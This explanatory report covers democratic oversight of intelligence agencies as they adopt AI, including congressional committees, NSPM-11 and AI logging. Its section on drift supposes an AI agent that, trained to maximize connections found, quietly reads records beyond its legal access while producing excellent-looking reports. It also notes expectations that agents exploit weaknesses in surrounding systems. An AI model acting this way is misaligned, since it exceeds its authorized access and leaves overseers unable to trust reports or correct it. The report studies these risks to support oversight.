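# Oversight of secret security and intelligence agencies staffed by AI

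## How are secret agencies overseen, and why are they the hardest case for democratic control?

An intelligence agency is a government body that gathers information others want to keep secret. It does this by methods such as intercepting phone calls and emails, photographing military bases from satellites, and recruiting foreign officials as informants. Its analysts use this material to make judgments for leaders such as presidents and generals, for example about whether an army massed on a border is about to cross it. Some agencies also carry out covert action, which means trying to change events abroad while hiding their government's role, for example by funding a political party or sabotaging a factory. The United States has eighteen intelligence agencies. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits informants and runs covert action, the National Security Agency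 (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a police force that also does domestic intelligence work.

Intelligence work depends on secrecy, since a target who learns that his phone is tapped will get another phone. Even Mike Mansfield, a senator who spent more than twenty years pressing for a committee to watch the CIA, said in the 1950s that the agency "must maintain secrecy to be effective", though he worried that secrecy invites abuse once people treat it as sacred (Senate Historical Office, *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2026). Democracy needs informed voters and a fairly free flow of information, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), while intelligence agencies run on need-to-know, the rule that people see a secret only if their job requires it. The usual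 compromise is to let a few people with security clearances monitor the agencies on the public's behalf. An overseer is any such person or body that is outside an agency's line of command and can check its work.

The goals of intelligence oversight are not fully settled. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), Zegart drew on interviews with more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. Between them they named four jobs for overseers: keeping agencies within the law, setting priorities and budgets, improving programs, and explaining to the public why secret agencies matter. Legislators and their staff emphasized keeping agencies within the law, while intelligence officials emphasized explaining their importance to the public.

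### Who does the checking

The American system of oversight dates from the 1970s, when press reports of spying on opponents of the Vietnam War led the Senate to open an inquiry under Senator Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee's hearings in 1975 exposed, among other things, an FBI program meant to cripple the civil rights and antiwar movements. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees in the Senate (1976) and the House (1977) and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978). The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) traces these reforms to the inquiry's findings.

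On paper, the two congressional intelligence committees can demand the most. Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed", including about planned activities, illegal activities and serious failures. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) traces this duty to a 1978 presidential order and a 1980 law. The president must also send them a finding, the written decision that authorizes a covert action. The committees hold closed hearings, write the yearly bill that authorizes intelligence activities, and answer to the full House and Senate. They can issue subpoenas, but the majority party controls that power, so it can change hands with elections. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterms and take over subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

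The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) decides in secret whether the government may carry out electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes and whether to approve the yearly rules for Section 702, a large program that collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. It can refuse permission or require changes. Its members are ordinary federal judges, and a higher court hears appeals from their rulings. In most cases, only the government's lawyers appear before them.

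Inspectors general audit and investigate agencies from the inside. The CIA got an independent one in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general, and the Senate confirms the choice. The inspector general reports to the head of the CIA, but also sends Congress's intelligence committees a report twice a year and must tell them of "significant problems and deficiencies".

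Agency lawyers see plans earlier than any of these people because officers ask them for a legal opinion on proposed operations, and a lawyer's refusal can stop an operation before it starts. But the lawyers work for the head of the agency whose plans they review, so they are a check but not overseers in the strict sense. Leaks are another check. A journalist has no power to demand anything from a spy agency, and an employee who hands over secrets risks prison, but a leak informs the public, which all the other checks keep out.

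Other democracies combine these elements differently. Britain and Canada, for instance, have full-time expert bodies that go into the agencies and inspect files.

Gibson (2017) argues in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* that having many overseers weakens oversight, because each leaves the hard work to the others and agencies go to whichever one will give the answer they want. His argument starts from theory, but Zegart described a similar pattern in an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell. She said members of the intelligence committees have complained for years that when they cut a program they think is useless, the agency goes to the separate committees that hand out the money and gets it restored. The Congressional Research Service also records the opposite view, that spreading the job over several committees makes more members aware of programs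 almost nobody else can see. Both views can be true, since more members may know a little about a program without anyone being responsible for knowing enough.

### Where overseers get their information

Overseers get most of what they know about an agency from the agency itself. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows far more than the other and the less informed side has to act on what it is given. Every legislature has this problem with every department, but a committee on farming or banking can also turn to lobbyists, professors, trade papers and angry constituents. In 1992 Mary Sturtevant, then on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013)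 revived her article because, by then, the committee was blocking one of its former lawyers from describing on the record how it worked.

Sturtevant counted about a dozen full-time budget staff, across both chambers, for programs that employed tens of thousands of people. The staff spent their time on the few new proposals each year, and the programs already running mostly escaped scrutiny. Her numbers are old, but the problem seems to persist. An article in War on the Rocks, a site on defense and strategy, reports that agencies clear different staff members for different programs, so often fewer than ten can look into any one issue. It also reports that committees must sometimes bargain for access with the agencies they are supposed to oversee.

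Legislators who depend on an agency for information can be left uninformed even if nobody lies to them, because they can't ask about a program they don't know exists. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) reports that Mike DeWine, a former senator, described intelligence officials who answered whatever he asked and volunteered nothing.

Intelligence officials sometimes give their overseers false answers. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then the head of US intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and he said it did not. AEI's *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls this a lie to Congress. Clapper later apologized for what he called an erroneous answer. The public found out within three months, and only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked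 documents.

Overseers can also prefer not to know. Before 1976 the Senate left the CIA to two small subcommittees that met rarely and kept no records. Usually only the chairman and the CIA director attended. When the Senate considered Mansfield's proposal for a proper committee in 1956, Senator Carl Hayden, who led one of the subcommittees, wrote, "What the Congress has needed to know in the past it has been told." Hayden had no way to tell whether that was true. The Senate voted the proposal down, 59 to 27.

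The Federation of American Scientists points out that many committee staff members once worked for the agencies, which gives them expertise and a clearance, but perhaps also a narrow outlook and a wish not to annoy a future employer.

Legislators asking about artificial intelligence have already faced the same problem. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed briefing on its use of AI chatbots, including any past incidents that had raised concern. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* shows how little they had to go on. Their letter cited public reports, and as members of the minority they could not back the request with a subpoena. Had it concerned an intelligence agency instead of the White House and the military, they would probably have had fewer public reports to cite.

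### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) introduced a now standard distinction between two ways a legislature can oversee the executive. In police patrol oversight, overseers inspect samples of an agency's work to catch and deter violations. In fire alarm oversight, they rely on affected people, interest groups and reporters to watch the agency, and step in when somebody complains. *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a Wilson Center paper, repeats McCubbins and Schwartz's image of Congress putting alarm boxes on street corners, building fire houses and sometimes sending out its own truck.

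McCubbins and Schwartz meant this as a defense of Congress. They argued that scholars who accused it of neglecting oversight had noticed only the lack of patrols. Alarms require little effort from legislators, because other people do the watching, and they direct attention to cases where somebody is hurt. Members also earn gratitude for fixing a constituent's problem, but not for an uneventful inspection.

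In 1990 the political scientist Joel Aberbach published figures suggesting that patrols had become more common than alarms, at least in the domestic policy areas he studied. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined 13 million public comments on proposed regulations and found that even in this open part of government, members of Congress respond to some alarms and not others.

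Oversight that depends on public complaints is harder in intelligence, because people must first know that something has happened to them. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it, and a taxpayer who gets a wrong bill can show it to a representative. Someone whose emails an analyst has read normally gets no notice and, if the agency does its work competently, will never find out. That person can't complain and will have great difficulty suing. There are also few interest groups to speak for them. Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence attracts only part of that interest. A 1996 House Intelligence Committee report concluded that intelligence has "no natural advocates in the public at large".

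Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called intelligence a "black box" when Grossman and Simon interviewed him in 2007. He compared it with the Walter Reed military hospital, where reporters from *The Washington Post* had just exposed a scandal that no department had brought to Congress. Unlike a surveillance program, a hospital has patients and visiting relatives who can talk to reporters.

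So when an alarm does sound, an insider has usually raised it. In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the US Army was secretly watching civilians at home. In 2005 *The New York Times* disclosed that the NSA was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants, a disclosure Grossman and Simon credit to agency whistleblowers. McCubbins and Schwartz's model relies on large numbers of affected outsiders to raise alarms, but in secret agencies that role falls to the few employees who happen to see something wrong and are willing to risk their careers to report it.

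That leaves patrols, and Congress does not seem to run many. By Zegart's count, the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, open and closed, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Members get little credit for work they can't discuss. Hearing counts are a crude measure, as Zegart concedes. They leave out phone calls from staff and plans that officials drop because they dread having to explain them. Still, nearly everyone she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse. Other parts of government are also secret or hard to understand, but intelligence is the hardest case for democratic control because secrecy keeps outsiders from raising an alarm and also leaves inspectors dependent on the agency to tell them where to look.

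### Three kinds of drift

Drift occurs when an agency, or an AI system it uses, moves away from what the law and elected officials authorized, whether or not anyone intends it. It can happen in quite different ways, and the differences matter to overseers.

The most ordinary way for an agency to exceed its legal limits is by mistake. For example, a filter meant to discard Americans' emails lets some through, or an analyst misreads a rule. Managers who discover an error have some reason to fix and report it, though embarrassment also gives them some reason to delay. The main difficulty is noticing the error in the first place.

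Misalignment, a problem specific to AI, occurs when a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. AI staffing means using AI systems for tasks that officers, analysts or lawyers used to do. In a modest case, a program translates an intercepted call and a person reads the translation. At the other extreme, an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases, networks or code. If asked who is paying for a smuggling ring, an AI agent might search bank records, read the results, choose the next search and write a list of names, with no person approving each step. Developers don't write such a system's behavior line by line. They train it on examples and on feedback about its results, and it can learn to pursue something other than what they had in mind.

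Suppose that training had rewarded the smuggling agent for the number of connections it found. Without any malice, it might learn to pull records it has no legal right to see, because they contain more connections. Its reports might look excellent. An official could then sincerely assure a committee that the agency was obeying the rules, and be wrong, because the official could not see how the software worked, just as the public cannot see the agency's files.

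The Church Committee mostly investigated abuse, in which leaders turn an agency against the public it serves. According to the Senate Historical Office, Army intelligence officers infiltrated civil rights groups and spied on members of Congress who criticized US policy, and the Nixon administration used the CIA to obstruct an FBI investigation into the administration's own crimes. In such cases, the people who brief the overseers may know about the abuse and have strong reasons to hide it. Fixing misalignment would not solve this problem, because an AI system that faithfully did whatever its operators asked would carry out abusive orders too. It might do so more smoothly than the Army could in the 1960s, when it needed officers willing to pose as antiwar protesters.

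If an overseer learns that an agency searched a senator's phone records, the cause might be a mistyped number, an AI agent following a trail of contacts, or an order from the director's office. The log entry could be identical in each case, but the first would call for correcting a filter, the second for withdrawing the system, and the third for a criminal investigation.

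## What work do AI systems already do in intelligence agencies?

Intelligence agencies have disclosed little about their use of AI. Most of what the public knows comes from speeches by agency heads, who want suppliers and recruits to see them as modern, and from news stories based on unnamed officials. These sources show that AI systems already process data and translate languages, that the CIA has used AI to write an intelligence report, and that the agencies plan to do much more with AI. No public source documents an AI agent carrying out an intelligence operation by itself.

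### What the agencies have announced

Among intelligence agencies, the CIA has said the most about its use of AI. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the past year and had recently produced its first "fully autonomous" intelligence report, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico article. Over the next few years, the CIA plans to put AI assistants into every platform its analysts use. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, describes these "AI coworkers" as drafting, editing, and sorting incoming material so that people read the most important items first. Ellis said humans would continue to make the important decisions. It is not publicly known what the autonomous report was about or whether anyone reviewed it before it went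 out.

At the end of June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, described a reorganization to speed up the adoption of new technology. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the CIA replaced its Directorate of Digital Innovation with a Directorate of Mission Systems, which handles cybersecurity, data and computing. The agency also moved offensive hacking to the Center for Cyber Intelligence and raised that center's rank. Ratcliffe announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize and connect the agency's records. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach", because none exists.

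The data sprint may matter more to overseers than the new offices, though this is an inference. Spy agencies have traditionally kept their files in separate compartments, so an officer who wanted another office's files had to ask, and that office could refuse. If the CIA connects the files without rebuilding those barriers in software, one search could reach all of them without giving any office the chance to refuse.

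The NSA's plans are known mainly from leaks. In early September its director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff that he would reorganize the agency around five mission centers for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports from unnamed sources that the centers will replace the existing directorates within about thirty days, and that Rudd knows the haste will "break things". The Washington Post's sources were unsure whether the centers will replace the old divisions or overlap with them, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of the Post's report. The NSA did not respond to the Post's request for comment. Collins reports that the new structure should reach full capacity in January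 2027.

There is one official statement and one second-hand report on the NSA's day-to-day use of AI, and the official statement is about future use. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief, who said AI would help analysts sift large stores of data and finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". The second-hand report comes from RedState, a partisan conservative site, whose article *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) quotes press coverage of the reorganization. The article says the NSA has already rolled out a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary" and got around a Pentagon ban on the AI company Anthropic to use the company's Mythos model.

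Allied services have said more about their aims for AI than about the systems they use. GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, published a paper on AI ethics in 2021 that presented AI as a way to help analysts cope with growing volumes of data, for example by mapping trafficking networks or finding signs of child abuse in online chat rooms. Canada's equivalent, the Communications Security Establishment, published an AI strategy in 2025. That October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said his service also had to think about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He was talking about threats to Britain, but an agency running such systems would face the same risk inside its own networks.

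### From a tool that answers to an agent that acts

These uses differ in how much they leave to people. A counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal. Leaders cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they hand the work of observing and interpreting to a service. When agencies staff with AI, they pass some of that work on again, from officers to software. Each time, a person stops making some decision, and that decision may no longer leave the record it used to. No agency has published what its AI systems store, so what follows is an inference from how such systems usually work.

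The most basic AI tools respond to requests. An officer asks for a translation or a search, gets a result, and decides what to do with it. Even these tools replace some human decisions, mainly decisions about what not to read. Suppose an analyst has ten thousand intercepted messages, and software ranks them so that she reads only the top fifty. Without the software, she would have skimmed a few hundred and put most of them aside. The system would have logged which ones she opened, and an inspector could have asked her why she dropped a particular message. Now a score determines which messages she skips, and an inspector can find out why a message was dropped only if the agency kept the score, the version of the model that produced it, and the model's instructions. Mistakes can do far more harm when the software ranks people instead of messages.

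AI assistants can also draft assessments, which involves choosing which sources to trust, which to leave out, and whether to write "probably" or "possibly". When people do this work, they leave behind earlier drafts, margin comments and emails from colleagues who disagree. These records have been very important to overseers. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Senate investigators could show how the agencies had misjudged Iraq's weapons, partly because specialists in the Energy and State Departments had written down their doubts. An AI system can produce a finished draft in one step, with no colleague to object. The CIA plans to use its assistants to verify findings as well as draft them. If one model does both, it may repeat its own error when checking, and the file will show that the draft passed.

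Ellis's assurance that humans will make the important decisions does not fully answer this concern. An analyst who approves a fluent AI draft still makes a decision, but may use much less judgment than the analyst who used to write it. The number of approvals could stay the same even if analysts put less thought into each one.

Something similar could happen to decisions about secrecy itself. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot program that will use AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). An American official who classifies a document normally has to note who made the decision and why, and overseers and historians can use that note to challenge the decision. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it is not public whether the pilot will include it.

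The most autonomous systems are agents that take the next step, such as opening another database or breaking into another computer, without a person deciding to. When officers do this work, many steps require a request, which a supervisor, a lawyer or another office approves or refuses in writing. An agent given broad permission at the start makes no such requests along the way. If agencies use agents this way, hacking seems a likely place to start, since the work already consists of software acting on other software. The Decoder reports that the Center for Cyber Intelligence will make greater use of AI, but does not say that it uses agents.

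An AI agent could leave a better record than a person does. Software can log every search in order, with a stated reason for each, and few officers would write all of that down. AI agents therefore don't have to make an agency harder to inspect, provided that the agency keeps the log, overseers can read it, and the stated reasons match what actually led the system to run each search.

The US military already requires records of this kind for one kind of work, writing software with AI. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect security or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also describes a rule that designated officials must be able to audit the AI services. The instruction would not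 apply to an analyst who uses AI to write an assessment.

### What the president has ordered

President Trump set the current American policy on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. The memorandum has four "pillars". Under the first, adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source AI where they can and build their own where they can't. Under assurance, systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. The accountability pillar forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

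Of these terms, controllability and steerability matter most for drift. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Requiring both is a sensible safeguard against misalignment, since officials should be able to direct the system, see what it does, and correct it. But both describe control by whoever runs the system, so neither protects against abusive orders.

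The definition of "AI incident response" covers the handling of degraded performance and of lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks. It does not clearly cover the smuggling agent described earlier, which works well and loses no data but reads records it is not authorized to read.

The assurance pillar also contains the clause that most affects AI companies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a strong case for this, since a military unit should not lose a tool mid-mission because its supplier changed its mind or was hacked. But it also means that a supplier that learns of misuse, or finds a dangerous fault in its model, can no longer switch the system off. An agency still could, but only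 if its own people noticed the problem or believed the supplier.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Mondaq's legal commentary *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Such limits were the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the president's science and national security advisers.

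NSPM-11 keeps "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" responsible for following the law and protecting civil liberties, so an agency head cannot blame the software. But it does not give Congress, the courts or inspectors general any part in checking whether agency heads meet that duty. The reports it requires go to the president's advisers and budget office. The committee that must help write the detailed rules is also entirely within the executive branch. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, its members represent the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA. NSPM-11 does not change existing laws on informing Congress.

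### What it replaced

NSPM-11 repealed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". NSM-25 also urged agencies to adopt AI quickly, but its companion framework banned certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. For "high-impact" uses, the framework required agencies to assess risks, test systems, train operators and keep a yearly inventory. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer and set up a board to govern its use of AI.

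One of the banned practices was circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. The ban was still in force in April 2026, when Ellis described the CIA's autonomous report. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent ban.

The White House said NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption", a charge that Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes and calls debatable. Nextgov/FCW's *NSPM-12* (2026), a contributor's opinion piece, supports the change and welcomes the two 2026 memoranda because they treat AI and cybersecurity as one problem. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. By contrast, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center,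 accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits parts of NSPM-11, criticizes others and suggests what Congress should do next.

How much protection the repeal removed depends on the rules that follow it. NSPM-11 required a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. The policy was to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, so a policy that followed them closely could restore a good part of what NSM-25 required. Methods for testing and verifying AI were due by October 3. As of late 2026, there is no sign that the government has published the policy or the methods. A classified annex,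 which Biden's memorandum also had, was due by September 3 as well, so even a published policy might not be complete.

On October 16, the NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant "uninstructed actions" in breach of their operators' rules. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition covers agents that depart from their instructions without any outside attacker, which is close to what NSPM-11's definition leaves out. The practices advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in the systems around them, and to bring in independent outside auditors. The practices, which do not require the NSA itself to follow them, are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, though those that deploy agents can use them too.

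## How much can legislative intelligence committees see?

NSPM-11 did not change the laws on informing Congress, so legislators must rely on their existing powers to learn how agencies use AI. Most of these powers belong to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Committee members can ask for almost anything, but they have to know what to ask for, and a small staff has to find time to check the answers.

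### How the committees work

Seventeen senators sit on the Senate committee. In 2026 nine were Republicans and eight voted with the Democrats, according to the roll calls in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Members' office entitles them to see secrets without a security clearance, but their staff need one. The staff do most of the daily work, such as reading agency reports and preparing questions for hearings.

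The committees do nearly all of this work in private. Agency officials brief the members, and no outside expert or reporter hears the answers. The committees even write their main law, the yearly intelligence bill, this way. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House committee followed its usual practice of approving the bill behind closed doors and releasing an unclassified version afterward.

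The yearly intelligence authorization bill has a public part and a classified annex. The public knows that the administration requested $81.9 billion for 2027 for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, but not how much any one program would get. The annex lists those amounts in a schedule that has the force of law. The appropriations committees and the president receive the annex, and any senator may read it under the intelligence committee's rules. The request for 2026 was also $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Because the amounts for each program are secret, an outsider comparing the two years can't tell whether agencies planned to spend more on AI and less on something else.

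Agencies must also follow instructions in the committees' reports. Congress wrote in the explanatory statement on the 2026 bill, published on GovInfo, that the executive branch "shall comply with" them. A committee can therefore order an agency to stop spending on a program without anyone outside knowing that the program or the order existed.

Members have few ways to share what they learn. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976, lets it pass classified information to other senators, but the committee must keep a written record of who received it, and those senators may not discuss it in open session. If the committee wants to publish a secret and the president objects, the full Senate decides.

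A dispute in May 2026 shows how these limits affect debate. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat with more than twenty-five years on the committee, filed two amendments to the classified annex about activities that gave him "deep concerns". The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline. Wyden replied that he had filed five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider an annex amendment, whenever a member submitted it. He appealed, but the nine Republicans outvoted the other eight members to set the appeal aside.

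Wyden and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, then voted against the whole bill and wrote that both the activities and the process worried them. Dissenters with full access can tell the public that something worries them but not what it is, so outsiders cannot tell what the activities were, whether they involved AI, or whether the two senators were right to worry.

### What the committees miss

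The staff is small for a budget of this size. In 1992, Mary Sturtevant counted about a dozen budget specialists across both chambers. If that many people divided the 2027 request evenly, each would cover almost $7 billion. Some clearances cover only certain programs, which further limits how many staff can review each one. In its 2026 report, the Senate committee said that "siloes" between secret military and intelligence programs in space impede oversight, and it asked for an annual briefing with nothing withheld.

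The committees also hear about some decisions late or not at all. The Senate committee wrote that it has "historically not received timely notice" when agency heads declassify information. Five of its Republicans complained that Avril Haines, who directed national intelligence under President Biden, did not tell Congress about adjustments to intelligence support for Israel after the October 2023 Hamas attacks. They said Congress saw no need for a specific notification rule when it created her post in 2004 because it expected directors to be open about such matters.

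The committees can't account for all of the agencies' money, though it should be easier to follow than secret operations. The House committee's 2026 bill criticizes the "opaqueness" of some budget materials and calls the amount of funding that agencies fail to document in them "significant". The law has required agencies to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but Federal News Network reports that only one has earned a clean audit.

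The same bill would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the committees. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) justified this by citing David Rush, a former senior CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in May. According to an FBI affidavit described in Michigan Public's *Ex-CIA official charged with stealing millions of dollars in gold bars* (2026), the CIA gave Rush a large sum in foreign currency and tens of millions of dollars in gold between November and March, after he said he needed them for his work. Prosecutors accuse him of keeping hundreds of gold bars, worth more than $40 million, at home. These are still allegations. Rush had not entered a plea when the Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* appeared, and parts of the case were under seal.

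The Rush case supports the ban less strongly than the committee's statement suggests. The public account describes an officer deceiving his own agency, not an agency hiding its spending from Congress. OPB's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* (2026) reports that the CIA became suspicious, investigated him and went to the FBI. Still, the gold left the CIA over several months, and nothing in the public record suggests that the committees noticed.

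A ban on concealment also restrains only officials who know what they are hiding. If Rush did fool his superiors, they could have given the committees honest but wrong briefings, as could an official who misunderstood an AI system. The ban would still need the Senate's agreement, and the Senate committee's bill has no matching section. The previous year's final bill left out House reforms to open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material.

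### Why Congress has left these weaknesses in place

Secrecy explains part of this, but Zegart argues in the 2011 study based on her interviews that Congress has also weakened its own oversight in two ways. Intelligence takes years to learn and few members arrive knowing much about it, yet when she wrote, House rules moved most members off the committee after eight years. The Senate had dropped a similar limit in 2004, which allowed Wyden to serve so long. Congress also splits control of the money, which lets agencies win back programs that the intelligence committees cut.

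Congress knows about both problems. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks, suggested that each chamber could give a single committee power over both intelligence policy and funding. Zegart argues that Congress did not do so because overseeing secret work wins members little credit and the reform would take power away from the appropriations committees.

Her evidence is more than a decade old, and incentives can't explain everything, since Wyden has spent a quarter of a century on work that earns him little public credit. But her explanation fits the fact that Congress has kept the split budget despite well-known advice to end it.

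Her account best explains why members neglect oversight, but partisanship also affects whom they investigate, since they tend to look hardest at the other party's president. In the Senate committee's 2026 report, five Republicans described abuses under Biden, such as a Homeland Security office producing analysis on domestic terrorism with no foreign link. Wyden wrote of "rampant lawbreaking" under Trump. Both complaints could be right, but each party has less reason to investigate while its own president is in office. Whistleblower protections, some of which had been in the committee's bills for five years, failed in a nine-to-eight party-line vote.

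The committee can still work across parties. It approved the 2027 bill by 14 votes to 3, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, called the bill "meaningful oversight" of the agencies (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

### What control of money can do

Defenders of the committees reply that an agency can't spend money without Congress, and that Congress has used this power to stop secret programs. The best-known example is from the 1980s, when the CIA was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, sponsored a series of limits on this spending, and in 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from paying for the rebels' war at all. White House staff then found money elsewhere, including from secret arms sales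 to Iran, and misled the committees about it. A Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales in 1986. The committees could control the agency's budget, but they failed to see that people outside the agency had taken over the work.

Committees can also force changes by investigating. The House Intelligence Committee looked into "anomalous health incidents", unexplained illnesses among American officials, many of them serving abroad. In *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Markup on the FY27 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, credited this oversight with the withdrawal of assessments that he said had misled both Biden and Trump.

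The Senate can also question a president's nominees before confirming them. Its 2027 bill would give up some of this power. Wyden objected that the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would no longer need confirmation. Those lawyers presumably advise on new uses of AI.

### What AI staffing changes

An AI system may make millions of decisions when committee staff can check only a few hundred. This is less of a problem if the staff can choose cases at random because, as with an opinion poll, the sample doesn't have to grow with the population. Suppose one search in a hundred breaks the rules. A random sample of 500 searches would then include at least one violation more than 99 percent of the time, whether the agency had run a hundred thousand searches or a hundred million.

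Volume does matter when violations are rare. If one search in a million breaks the rules, the same sample would almost certainly miss every violation, even though a hundred million searches would include about a hundred. Committees also seem to seldom get a random sample, because agency officials mostly decide what to show them. How much this matters in practice is still open to argument, because no agency has published how many decisions its AI systems make.

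The officials who brief the committees may also not understand the AI systems they describe. The October 2026 practices for AI agents, which the NSA helped issue, are some indirect evidence of this, because they show that government experts already expect agents to sometimes surprise the people in charge. But there is no publicly known case of an official misinforming a committee because an AI system behaved unexpectedly.

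Human analysts cannot always explain their judgments either. An experienced analyst may distrust a source without being able to say quite why. An AI system is easier to examine in one respect. The agency could run it again in front of committee staff, change one fact, and see whether the conclusion changes, which nobody can do with a judgment a person made last year. This would work only if the agency had saved the model and all its inputs and let the staff choose the tests.

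The committees already have fewer officials to question, but the known cause is policy rather than AI. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, cut her office's staff by about 40 percent in 2025, and Ratcliffe promised to shrink the CIA by more than 1,000 positions over several years. *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration fired or forced out hundreds of officers, including at least two analysts involved in an assessment that contradicted the White House's policy on Venezuela.

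If agencies fill these gaps with AI, the committees could lose some of their best witnesses. The Senate's inquiry into the Iraq intelligence could draw on specialists who had doubted their colleagues' conclusions. An AI system may record a low confidence score, but it won't ask to meet privately with committee staff to warn that its superiors are ignoring the evidence. The House committee's bill would "significantly" increase funding for advanced AI models, though the public version gives no amount.

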